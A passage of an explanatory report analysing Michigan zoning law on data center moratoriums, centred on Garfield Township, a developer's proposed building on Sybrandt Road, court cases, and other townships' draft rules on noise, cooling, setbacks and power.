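Interlochen Public Radio told its audience that Michigan law forbids a complete ban on specific land uses. Many officials describe the law in the same way, but it is narrower than that. The rule is in section 207 of the Zoning Enabling Act (MCL 125.3207), and a developer who relies on it has to establish several things:

- The zoning has the effect of totally prohibiting the land use within the township.
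- There is a "demonstrated need" for the use, either in the township or in the surrounding area.
- The township has a location where the use would be appropriate.
- The use is lawful.

If any of these is missing, section 207 does not prevent a ban. Michigan has had such a rule since 1978, when legislators responded to local governments that had shut out mobile homes, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan. The need for housing is fairly easy to show, because people need to live near their work and families, but the need for a data center in a particular township is much harder to show. A signal in fiber-optic cable travels about 125 miles in a thousandth of a second, so a server hundreds of miles away can often do the same job.

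The research council notes that nobody has directly litigated this question for hyperscale data centers. Cervenka would have had a weak case without a tenant. A local hospital or manufacturer that needed servers nearby would have been better evidence of need and might have made the project more popular.

Garfield could not easily argue that it has no appropriate location, since its own ordinance had allowed data centers in two industrial districts. It could argue that a moratorium postpones data centers rather than totally prohibiting them. A developer might cite the Ellington ruling, in which Ludington wrote that the moratorium there prevented any use of land for wind energy, "albeit temporarily." But he was deciding which procedure Ellington should have followed and did not apply section 207. A one-year halt seems unlikely to count as a total prohibition while officials are writing rules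 to replace it. A series of extensions with little progress on the rules would be harder to defend.

The school district's Sabin Data Center may also help the township. If a data center already operates in Garfield, the township can claim that its zoning has not totally excluded data centers. A developer would answer that servers for local schools are different from a commercial building that rents out computing. The ordinance's broad definition favors the township because it treats both as the same land use. If officials split the definition by size, the Sabin building would show only that Garfield allows small data centers.

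The permanent ban that Shannon DeBruyn requested in July would therefore not necessarily have been illegal. But Garfield would have taken the risk that a developer could prove a need for data centers, and it would have had to pay lawyers to argue the question in court.

### Vested rights and the incomplete application

A vested right protects a landowner from later zoning changes. To get one in Michigan, the owner generally needs a valid building permit and must have started substantial construction. The Michigan Supreme Court took this approach in *City of Lansing v. Dawley* (1929). Preparations such as drawing up plans do not count.

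Cervenka had no building permit, had not begun construction and had not completed his site plan application, so he almost certainly had no vested right. A complete application would not have given him one either. Under the *Charter Township of Garfield Zoning Ordinance*, a completeness review only determines whether staff have enough information to continue, and it "shall not constitute a decision" on whether the project meets the rules.

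A developer can make the more modest claim that the township had to review its application under the rules in force when it arrived. This is the dispute in Gibraltar, a city of just under 5,000 people south of Detroit. The developer Raeden and the landowner Cal Realty want to put a 100 MW data center in an existing building at a former steel site. They sued in federal court on August 17 because the city had adopted a one-year moratorium after receiving their site plan, Planet Detroit reported.

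Their project, like Cervenka's, would reuse an industrial building where the zoning allowed data centers, and both developers promised closed-loop cooling. But Raeden maintains that its application met all the city's criteria, while Cervenka chose to leave out required plans, so a win for Raeden might not help him much.

Cervenka would gain more if a court declared Garfield's own moratorium void. In the Ellington ruling, Ludington held that the wind company was entitled to a review under the existing ordinance, but he set no timetable because that ordinance had no deadlines. Garfield's ordinance sets short ones. Cervenka could finish his site plan and ask the staff to review it without a public hearing, the result the township adopted the moratorium to avoid.

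He would have to act before the township changed its permanent rules. Michigan courts generally apply the zoning in force when they decide a case, unless the local government changed it in bad faith. Garfield has good evidence of good faith, since Sych was already recommending special use permits in February, four months before Cervenka spoke to the board. Adopting a moratorium after a developer appears is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Brian Connolly, a University of Michigan professor who studies real estate, told Planet Detroit that local governments naturally wait to act until a new use seems to be coming.

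### Takings and the length of the delay

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the use of property severely enough, even when the owner keeps the land. A developer might argue that a moratorium takes the property's value for as long as the moratorium lasts.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered this issue in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on certain land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. Landowners argued that a halt on all use of their land was automatically a taking, however short. The court rejected this argument, partly because the land would recover its value when the halt ended. It also worried that officials would rush their planning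 if every delay cost them money.

Courts instead weigh the facts of each case: how much money the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of regulation the government imposed. Garfield would do well on all three. Its moratorium can last 18 months at most, a little over half the length of the one at Lake Tahoe. The owner of the Sybrandt Road building can still use it for manufacturing or storage. Cervenka may have temporarily lost a more profitable use, but the utility had described him as a speculative customer and no tenant had publicly committed to the building.

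Michigan cases also favor the township. The state Court of Appeals found no taking in a 2001 case over a moratorium in Montague Township, and a federal court rejected a constitutional challenge to one in Rockwood in 2006. A federal appeals court upheld a 182-day moratorium in Van Buren Township in 2005, in a case that also involved free speech. But in a 1983 case about billboards in St. Joseph Township, the state Court of Appeals remarked that courts do not regard moratoriums favorably.

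The first year of the moratorium is much more likely to survive a lawsuit than the extension. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who works with municipalities on data center rules, told Michigan Public that courts have generally accepted moratoriums of six months to a year. Michigan State University Extension expects judges to be skeptical of anything longer than a year. It suggests a six-month limit, with one extension of up to six months if officials can point to new facts. Garfield's moratorium could last up to 18 months.

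A developer who challenged an extension would probably quote Sych's comment in February that the new rules would not be hard to put together. Garfield would need to show what its staff had done during the first year and why they needed more time. It could also let landowners apply for a hardship waiver. Marengo Township will consider waivers if it extends its moratorium, and Orion Township's moratorium included one when the Court of Appeals upheld it. The news reports on Garfield's moratorium do not mention a waiver.

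In the Ellington case, the ruling came almost a year after the company sued. A suit filed against Garfield in December 2026 and decided at the same speed would end in late 2027, after the moratorium's first year. A judge could issue a temporary order much sooner, but the developer would have to show that waiting would cause serious harm.

### Are other municipalities losing in court?

McManus's claim that municipalities with "knee-jerk moratoriums" were losing in court is only partly right. Moratoriums in Gibraltar and Wixom, a Detroit suburb, were being challenged in court by August 25.

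A developer sued the city of Wixom on August 7 after the city council refused to exempt it from a six-month moratorium, according to *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium* (Rajkovic, 2026). The company had assembled 54 acres for an industrial park and then proposed a data center campus of about 519,000 square feet. It alleges that the city used the company's rough site plan to write rules that no data center could meet. Planet Detroit reported that the city was considering finishing its rules and ending the moratorium early, which could settle the dispute.

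Neither city had lost in court when McManus spoke. The Gibraltar suit was eight days old, and the city had not responded. As of December 2026, no court was known to have ruled against a data center moratorium in Michigan. Connolly expects moratoriums on new land uses to hold up in court, though he thinks cities can get into trouble if they keep extending them. He suspects Raeden sued mainly to get Gibraltar to negotiate, since a city that loses may have to pay damages and legal fees.

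Cases in other states do not support McManus either:

- **Logan County, Illinois.** The county's own state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid, according to Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*. This was a legal officer's opinion and not a court ruling.
- **Hill County, Texas.** A developer sued for $100 million, and the county rescinded its moratorium two weeks after adopting it, the Texas Tribune reported. The county gave up before a court could decide.
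- **Nashville, Tennessee.** In October a federal court largely dismissed a developer's suit over the city's moratorium, according to Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. The developer can try again, because the judge dismissed the case without prejudice, as Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* explains.

McManus may have been thinking of Ellington Township, which did lose because of its procedure. That case was eight years old and about wind turbines, but it supports his broader point that a hasty resolution can fail in court. His statement still gave residents the misleading impression that judges were striking down data center moratoriums in 2026.

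Lawsuits also seem to be rare. Michigan had at least 52 moratoriums by late June, and Planet Detroit's August report identified only two, in Wixom and Gibraltar, as facing suits. The true number of moratoriums may be much higher. In CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium*, 39% of local governments reported having one in spring 2026. If that held for every township, city and village in the state, there would be more than 600. That is hard to believe, so CLOSUP may have asked the question of only some of them.

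### Saline Township and Lyon Township

The developer Related Digital and the landowners sued Saline Township over a refused rezoning, not a moratorium. People often cite the case as a warning to townships that resist data centers. The Michigan Townships Association calls it a "cautionary tale" and points out that Saline had no ordinance on data centers at the time.

At a joint meeting of Saline Township's board and planning commission on October 1, 2025, members voted 4–1 to negotiate a settlement, according to Sheldon in *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*. A county judge then signed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. The developer agreed to contribute $12 million, including $8 million for local fire departments, if the project received a property tax exemption. The judgment also requires closed-loop cooling and limits noise and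 future expansion, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan.

A resident, Kathryn Haushalter, later tried to intervene, alleging that the township had not voted on the settlement in public. The judge refused in February 2026 because the case was closed, according to Planet Detroit. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Saline could keep the data center out, so the case sets no precedent for Garfield. But it shows how much pressure a lawsuit can put on a township of about 2,200 people. Garfield has nearly nine times as many residents and presumably a larger budget for lawyers.

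Lyon Township had a different problem, since it had approved the Project Flex campus before adopting its moratorium. The local radio station WHMI reported the board's vote the morning after it happened, on March 2, 2026, which makes that date more reliable than the May date given by Michigan Public. The moratorium applied to new applications and was to run through September 8 (Rajkovic, 2026, *Lyon Twp Board Enacts Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Center Projects*).

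Even in Lyon, the moratorium could have affected part of the project. In July one of the three Project Flex developers withdrew its application and planned to submit another, according to WHMI's *Wixom City Council Denies Request for Waiver to Data Center Moratorium*. If the township treated the replacement as a new application, the developer would have had to wait until the moratorium ended and then meet any new rules.

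## September to December 2026: writing the permanent rules

As of early December 2026, Garfield Township did not appear to have published a draft of its permanent data center rules. Local news reports that autumn covered other subjects. The Ticker's *Garfield Township Approves South Airport Sewer Work, Townline Rezoning, Trail Projects* reported that trustees spent much of their October 13 meeting on sewer repairs, a rezoning and trails. The planning commission's November 18 agenda had two housing projects, a car wash, a cell tower and two rezoning requests (Milligan, 2026, *“Educator Village,” More Projects on Garfield Agenda*). In late November, The Ticker's *Shelters, PILOTS & New Developments* said housing had "dominated the conversation" in the township since summer.

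The work may still have been under way. News articles leave out minor agenda items, and planning staff can research other townships' rules for months before bringing anything to a meeting.

The schedule is not tight yet. The enabling amendment probably took 34 days from its first hearing to adoption, and publishing a notice and waiting for an amendment to take effect can add about three weeks. At that pace, the planning commission would need to hold its hearing on the data center rules by the end of June 2027 for them to be in force on August 25. If the moratorium ended without new rules or an extension, data centers would again be allowed by right in both industrial districts.

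### How quickly other townships are working

Comstock Township, near Kalamazoo, also has a one-year moratorium and no applications. On October 22, its planning commission went through a sample ordinance section by section, took no votes and arranged for outside presentations (Public Media Network, *Comstock Township Planning Commission Begins Review of Sample Data Center Ordinance*, 2026). The commissioners were still working from sample ordinances on November 12, and staff told them the township had to work in good faith during the pause (Public Media Network, *Comstock Township Planning Commission Advances Data Center and Solar Ordinance Work*, 2026). Public meetings like these would help Comstock defend an extension in court.

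Lowell Township, east of Grand Rapids, assigned an advisory committee to draft its rules. On November 16 the committee presented the township board with a proposed ordinance of nearly 30 pages, according to Meyer's *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments* (2026).

Marion Township, in Livingston County in southeast Michigan, adopted a six-month moratorium in February 2026 but needed more time. In June its planning commissioners put off further discussion until the board hired a planner, according to minutes in a July meeting packet from Marion Township (2026). A county planner then prepared two competing drafts, which appear in the August packet from Marion Township (2026). By then the board had extended the moratorium to February 2027, although the planner's memo misprints the year as 2026.

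Girard Township, in Branch County on the Indiana border, was much faster. Its planning commission held a hearing on July 2, and the board unanimously adopted an ordinance the following week (Briscoe, 2026, *Girard Township adopts strict zoning regulations for data centers*). The old rules had covered only setbacks and parking, so a data center would have faced no specific limits on noise, heat or light.

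Girard shows that a township can act in weeks if it keeps its choices simple. Garfield's staff listed more options than Girard considered, and each would affect the Sybrandt Road building differently.

### Requiring a special use permit

Trustees and planning commissioners both favored special use permits, so requiring them is the change Garfield is most likely to make. Cervenka would then have to present his project at a public hearing and persuade the planning commission that it met the ordinance's eleven requirements. The commission could refuse the permit or set a noise limit for that building.

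The change would also make it riskier for Cervenka to prepare an application. Under the old rules, a developer who paid for complete drawings and met the standards could count on approval. With a special use permit, he would still have to pay for a full site development plan, but the commission could turn him down and make him wait a year to reapply. He had hoped to settle the land use before paying for engineering. Garfield could let small developers do this through a two-stage review, though the first stage would have to leave noise and drainage undecided.

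A permit could also address the unknown tenant. Marion Township's drafts require a new owner or operator to notify the township within 30 days, and they require anyone who modifies an approved plan to apply again under the rules in force at the time. If Garfield adopted similar wording, a tenant would need the commission's approval to replace Cervenka's closed-loop cooling with evaporative towers.

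### Choosing an industrial district

Planning commissioners suggested that Garfield might limit data centers to specific industrial zones. The township has two, and news reports describe the Sybrandt Road parcels as industrial without saying which zone they are in. The limit would affect Cervenka only if it excluded that zone. He would then need the township board to rezone the land or amend the ordinance before he could apply for a permit.

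Either choice could fit poorly because the best data center sites depend on power lines and distance from homes, which may not match district boundaries.

Marion considered three ways to choose where data centers could go. One draft would allow them in the Rural Residential district, within a mile of a high-voltage line. The other would create an overlay along D-19, a main road. An overlay adds rules to a mapped area on top of its existing zoning. The county planner also suggested allowing data centers only in the industrial and highway service districts, which have little vacant land left, and relaxing the limits on height and lot coverage there.

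Garfield could use an overlay to direct data centers toward the industrial land around the Cass Road substation. Cervenka's site is next to the substation and would probably qualify. Residents who oppose his project might prefer a map that excluded the site, so an overlay would bring the dispute over his building into the drafting of the rules.

Marion also requires at least 2,500 feet between data centers, including any in neighboring communities. The same rule could unexpectedly disqualify Cervenka's building in Garfield. The school district's Sabin Data Center, a room of servers, is also in the Cass Road area, and the rule could apply if Sabin were within 2,500 feet of the building and counted as a data center.

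### Splitting the definition

A new definition would need a measure of size. Floor area is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to electricity use and noise. A limit in megawatts is closer to residents' concerns, but the township would need regular reports from the operator or the utility to enforce it.

Other townships have sorted data centers in different ways. Williamstown Township's *Data Center Regulations* (2026) separates them partly by type, and requires special land use approval for hyperscale centers, colocation centers (which rent space to several customers) and centers in shipping containers. In September, Commerce Township, northwest of Detroit, held a hearing on dividing data centers into two tiers, each with its own list of where it would be allowed, according to its planning commission's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026).

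Marion's second draft uses four tiers based on floor area, each with a minimum lot size. It also requires data center buildings in every tier to stand at least 150 feet from the lot lines. The last column of the table shows how much ground that setback would leave for a building on a square lot of the minimum size.

| Marion's tier | Floor area (square feet) | Minimum lot | Room left for a building (square feet) |
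|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Under 10,000 | 1 acre | None |
| Small-scale | Under 25,000 | 2 acres | None |
| Large-scale | 25,000 to 99,999 | 7 acres | About 63,600 |
| Hyper-scale | 100,000 or more | 10 acres | About 129,600 |

A lot has to measure more than 300 feet in both directions to leave any room to build, and a square two-acre lot measures only about 295 feet on each side. The draft therefore makes it impossible to build on the lots it sets aside for the smallest data centers. This looks like an oversight, since the planner added tiers to the single-size draft and kept its setbacks. The commissioners had not yet chosen between the two versions.

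Cervenka's 3.45 acres would be large enough for the small-scale tier but less than half the minimum for the large-scale one. His project could therefore qualify only if the building had less than 25,000 square feet of floor space, and news reports do not give its size. Even then, the setbacks would leave only about 7,700 square feet to build on in the middle of a square site, and the existing building almost certainly extends beyond that area. A required landscape buffer 100 feet wide would take up about three-quarters of the land if it went all the way around.

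Marion's tiers also show why floor area is a poor measure. At the power density the Kalamazoo cannabis building could reach, a 24,000-square-foot data center would draw about 11 MW and still count as small. Two little server buildings on one site would count as hyper-scale, because that tier includes any project with more than one principal building.

If Garfield based its size tiers on megawatts, it could treat a hospital's 0.1 MW server building differently from a 20 MW one without measuring either building, but it would still have to choose the cutoff. Rush County's 5 MW cutoff would put Cervenka's project in a higher tier if he used all the power he said was available. Williamstown's 150-kilowatt cutoff would do so even if he used only one percent of it.

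### A noise limit

A decibel limit would close the most obvious gap in Garfield's industrial rules. Both of Marion's August drafts set the limit at 40 decibels from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. and 35 at night, measured as an average at the project boundary. Dowagiac's limits are 65 and 55 decibels.

Forty decibels is about as loud as a quiet library. The ten cooling units in the earlier example, each producing 75 decibels at 25 feet, had a combined noise level of 67 decibels at 200 feet. Cervenka would have to reduce that by 12 decibels to meet Dowagiac's night limit and by 32 to meet Marion's. A 32-decibel reduction means removing more than 99.9% of the sound energy, which would be very hard for outdoor equipment on a small site.

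However, Marion's drafts allow a data center to be up to 5 decibels louder than the background where the background noise is already above the limit. This exception would matter a lot on Sybrandt Road. If the background around the Sara Lee plant is 50 decibels at night, Cervenka's limit would be 55, the same as in Dowagiac. Garfield would need to specify who measures the background and when, because a reading taken beside a running factory could raise the limit for the rest of the night.

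Marion's drafts also cover low-frequency hum, which the ordinary decibel scale, dB(A), largely discounts. They allow a gap of no more than 10 decibels between the dB(A) reading and one on a second scale, dB(C), which gives hum more weight. If the equipment produces a steady single tone, as transformers often do, the limit falls by 5 decibels. The operator must also pay for an expert to check the noise every year.

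These rules would suit the Sybrandt Road project better than a plain decibel limit, because the screening Cervenka promised would do less to block a hum. The drafts also allow generator testing only between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. Cervenka could easily follow that rule, and the neighbors would not hear test runs in the evening.

### Cooling and water

Marion's drafts require closed-loop cooling, which Cervenka has already promised. But they do not define the term, which could allow systems that also evaporate water outdoors. A fine of $5,000 a day for "wet cooling operation" suggests that Marion meant to prohibit evaporation too. Garfield could avoid this ambiguity by prohibiting evaporative cooling directly or by capping the gallons a data center may use each day.

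Marion would also require connections to public water and sewer lines. In her July list of possible additions, county planner Martha Haglund suggested requiring applicants to get the water provider's approval and show that the provider has enough capacity. That would be useful in Garfield, where Traverse City supplies the water. The city could object before the township approved a building, and the township could check a later tenant's water use against a written allocation.

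In October, Garfield's trustees paid for repairs to 1,000 feet of sewer main near the intersection of Cass and South Airport roads, where the pipe had failed twice in a year, according to The Ticker. The township's capital plan includes more than $20 million of water and sewer projects for 2027 alone. It is unclear whether the repaired pipe would serve Sybrandt Road, but after two failures, officials would have good reason to ask how much wastewater a new data center would send into the sewers.

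Marion's August drafts also prohibit data centers from discharging wastewater directly into open water. Haglund added this after the developer in Saline Township applied for a state permit to discharge into the Saline River. The planner warned that the state could still grant such a permit if a project met state water quality standards, so a local rule might not prevent the discharge.

### Electricity and batteries

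A township can't set electricity prices, but it can ask for proof that a developer has arranged the power. Marion Township's July draft requires a written agreement showing that a utility has approved the connection. Under that rule, Cervenka would have had to finish his "customized agreement" with Traverse City Light & Power before applying. The utility would then have settled the questions about upgrades and minimum bills while the township could still refuse the project.

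Haglund also offered sample wording for a host community fee, an annual payment for the strain a data center puts on public services. The developer would pay $15,000 for every 20 MW of continuous average power use and $500 for every 10,000 gallons of water used on an average day. The planner described the amounts as examples.

The electricity fee would be tiny for Cervenka's building. At a steady 20 MW, he would pay $15,000 a year, about 0.1% of the roughly $14 million the power would cost. If the township charged only for complete blocks of 20 MW, he might pay nothing, because a building with a 20 MW maximum would almost always average less. Garfield would need a much higher rate to raise meaningful money, and a lawyer would have to decide whether that charge was a legitimate fee or an illegal tax.

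Marion's ban on battery storage would be a more serious obstacle. In July one commissioner said that batteries should be allowed only as a site's principal use, and the August drafts state that "Battery Storage is prohibited." The commissioners may have been thinking of large battery plants that serve the grid. But read literally, the rule would also prohibit the backup batteries that keep servers running for the few minutes before generators take over. Cervenka's application included such batteries, and almost any commercial data center would have them.

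### Paying for the cleanup

In February, Sych was worried about what would happen to a data center after its operator left. Under Marion's drafts, before construction begins, the developer must set aside 125% of the estimated cost of removing the facility and restoring the site. An independent third party makes the estimate, and the developer must update it at least every three years.

The July draft accepts only cash or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. It treats a data center as abandoned after six months without operating and gives the owner a year to restore the land to its original shape.

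Those terms make sense for a farm field but not for Sybrandt Road, where the building already exists. If a data center there closed, Garfield would probably want the owner to remove the generators, fuel, batteries and transformers and leave a usable industrial building. A guarantee that covered only removing the equipment would be cheaper for Cervenka and would still protect the township from the cleanup it is most likely to be left with.

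### When strict rules become a ban

Girard's ordinance limits data centers to industrial land, and the township has only one industrial parcel. A data center can therefore open there only if that parcel suits the project and its owner is willing to sell or lease it. If the owner refused, the ordinance would in effect ban data centers.

Marion's first draft would open a large rural area to data centers but require a paved road and public water and sewer service, which would be expensive to extend there. Haglund told the commissioners that these costs could deter developers but that a project would still be "feasible." The draft also sets a 10-acre minimum, almost three times the size of Cervenka's site.

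Rules like these may be easier to defend in court than a total ban, because the state's exclusionary zoning rule applies only to total bans. But a judge could consider the rules' combined effect. A township would have trouble claiming that it allows data centers if it permits them in one district, requires setbacks that no lot there can meet and sets a noise limit below the existing background noise. The developer suing Wixom makes a similar accusation.

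Garfield is less exposed to this than Girard because it has two industrial districts and more than one possible site. It could still accidentally ban data centers if it copied another township's numbers. Marion's setbacks would exclude most small industrial lots, and reusing an existing building is possible only on lots that have one. Before the planning commission's hearing, staff could check whether the draft would allow a data center on any actual parcel, including those on Sybrandt Road.

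Borrowing can also bring in rules that make no sense. Marion's drafts include fines for failing to pay a carbon fee and for an "on-site renewable failure," but the drafts do not appear to require a carbon fee or on-site renewable power. The planner flagged the whole list of penalties for the township's attorney to review.

### Van Buren Township and Google

On October 14, Van Buren Township, near Detroit's main airport, approved the final site plan for a 1,000 MW Google data center. The planning commission voted 5–1 after nearly an hour of comments from supporters and opponents, according to *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026). The project is fifty times the maximum load of Cervenka's, and Google expects it to start drawing power by late 2027, before a data center on Sybrandt Road could plausibly open.

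Google had much more to show the commissioners. State environmental regulators had approved its wetland permits in August, and utility regulators had approved a 20-year power contract with DTE on October 1. Several commissioners praised the company for working with the township to limit noise. Commissioner Medina Atchinson said that if the township was going to get a data center, "I personally would want Google."

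Cervenka had no named tenant, no power contract and no complete site plan, so Garfield's commissioners could not have made a similar judgment about who would run the building, even if they had wanted to approve it. A small developer can't easily prepare as thoroughly as Google did, but he could bring a tenant's equipment specifications and a draft agreement with the utility.

Google also has far more land, about 280 acres, so its campus would draw about 3.5 MW per acre at full load, compared with 5.8 MW per acre on Sybrandt Road. The larger project will affect the grid much more overall, but its designers have more room to keep noisy equipment away from neighbors.

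Neighbors continued to complain after the approval, telling Bridge Michigan that construction noise and dust were already affecting them. A limit on operating noise might not solve that problem, so Garfield may want separate rules for construction hours and dust. Cervenka would need fewer of these rules because he plans to keep the existing building, but installing generators and transformers would still take months.

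### What the state could change

State legislators could pass laws that overtake Garfield's work before the moratorium ends. A Detroit City Planning Commission presentation (2026) listed a December 2025 proposal to repeal the state's data center tax breaks. The state Senate's moratorium proposal and the bills for stricter requirements were also pending by June. None is known to have become law by early December 2026.

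Those bills will lapse if they do not pass by the end of 2026, when the Michigan legislature's two-year session ends. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them in January 2027, when a new governor and legislature take office.

Repealing the tax breaks would not change Garfield's zoning power, and it would have little effect on Cervenka's finances because his building would probably employ too few people to qualify for them. A statewide moratorium could matter more, because if legislators passed a one-year halt in the spring of 2027, it could last into 2028 and delay his project even if Garfield had finished its rules on time.

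A state law that overrode local zoning would be a bigger threat to the township's plans. In 2023 Michigan gave developers of large wind, solar and battery projects a way to seek state approval when local zoning blocked them. The data center proposals reported in 2026 would have restricted the industry, and the polls gave legislators little reason to override townships instead. If the state did eventually set its own standards, a township with workable rules would be better placed to argue for keeping them than one with only a moratorium.
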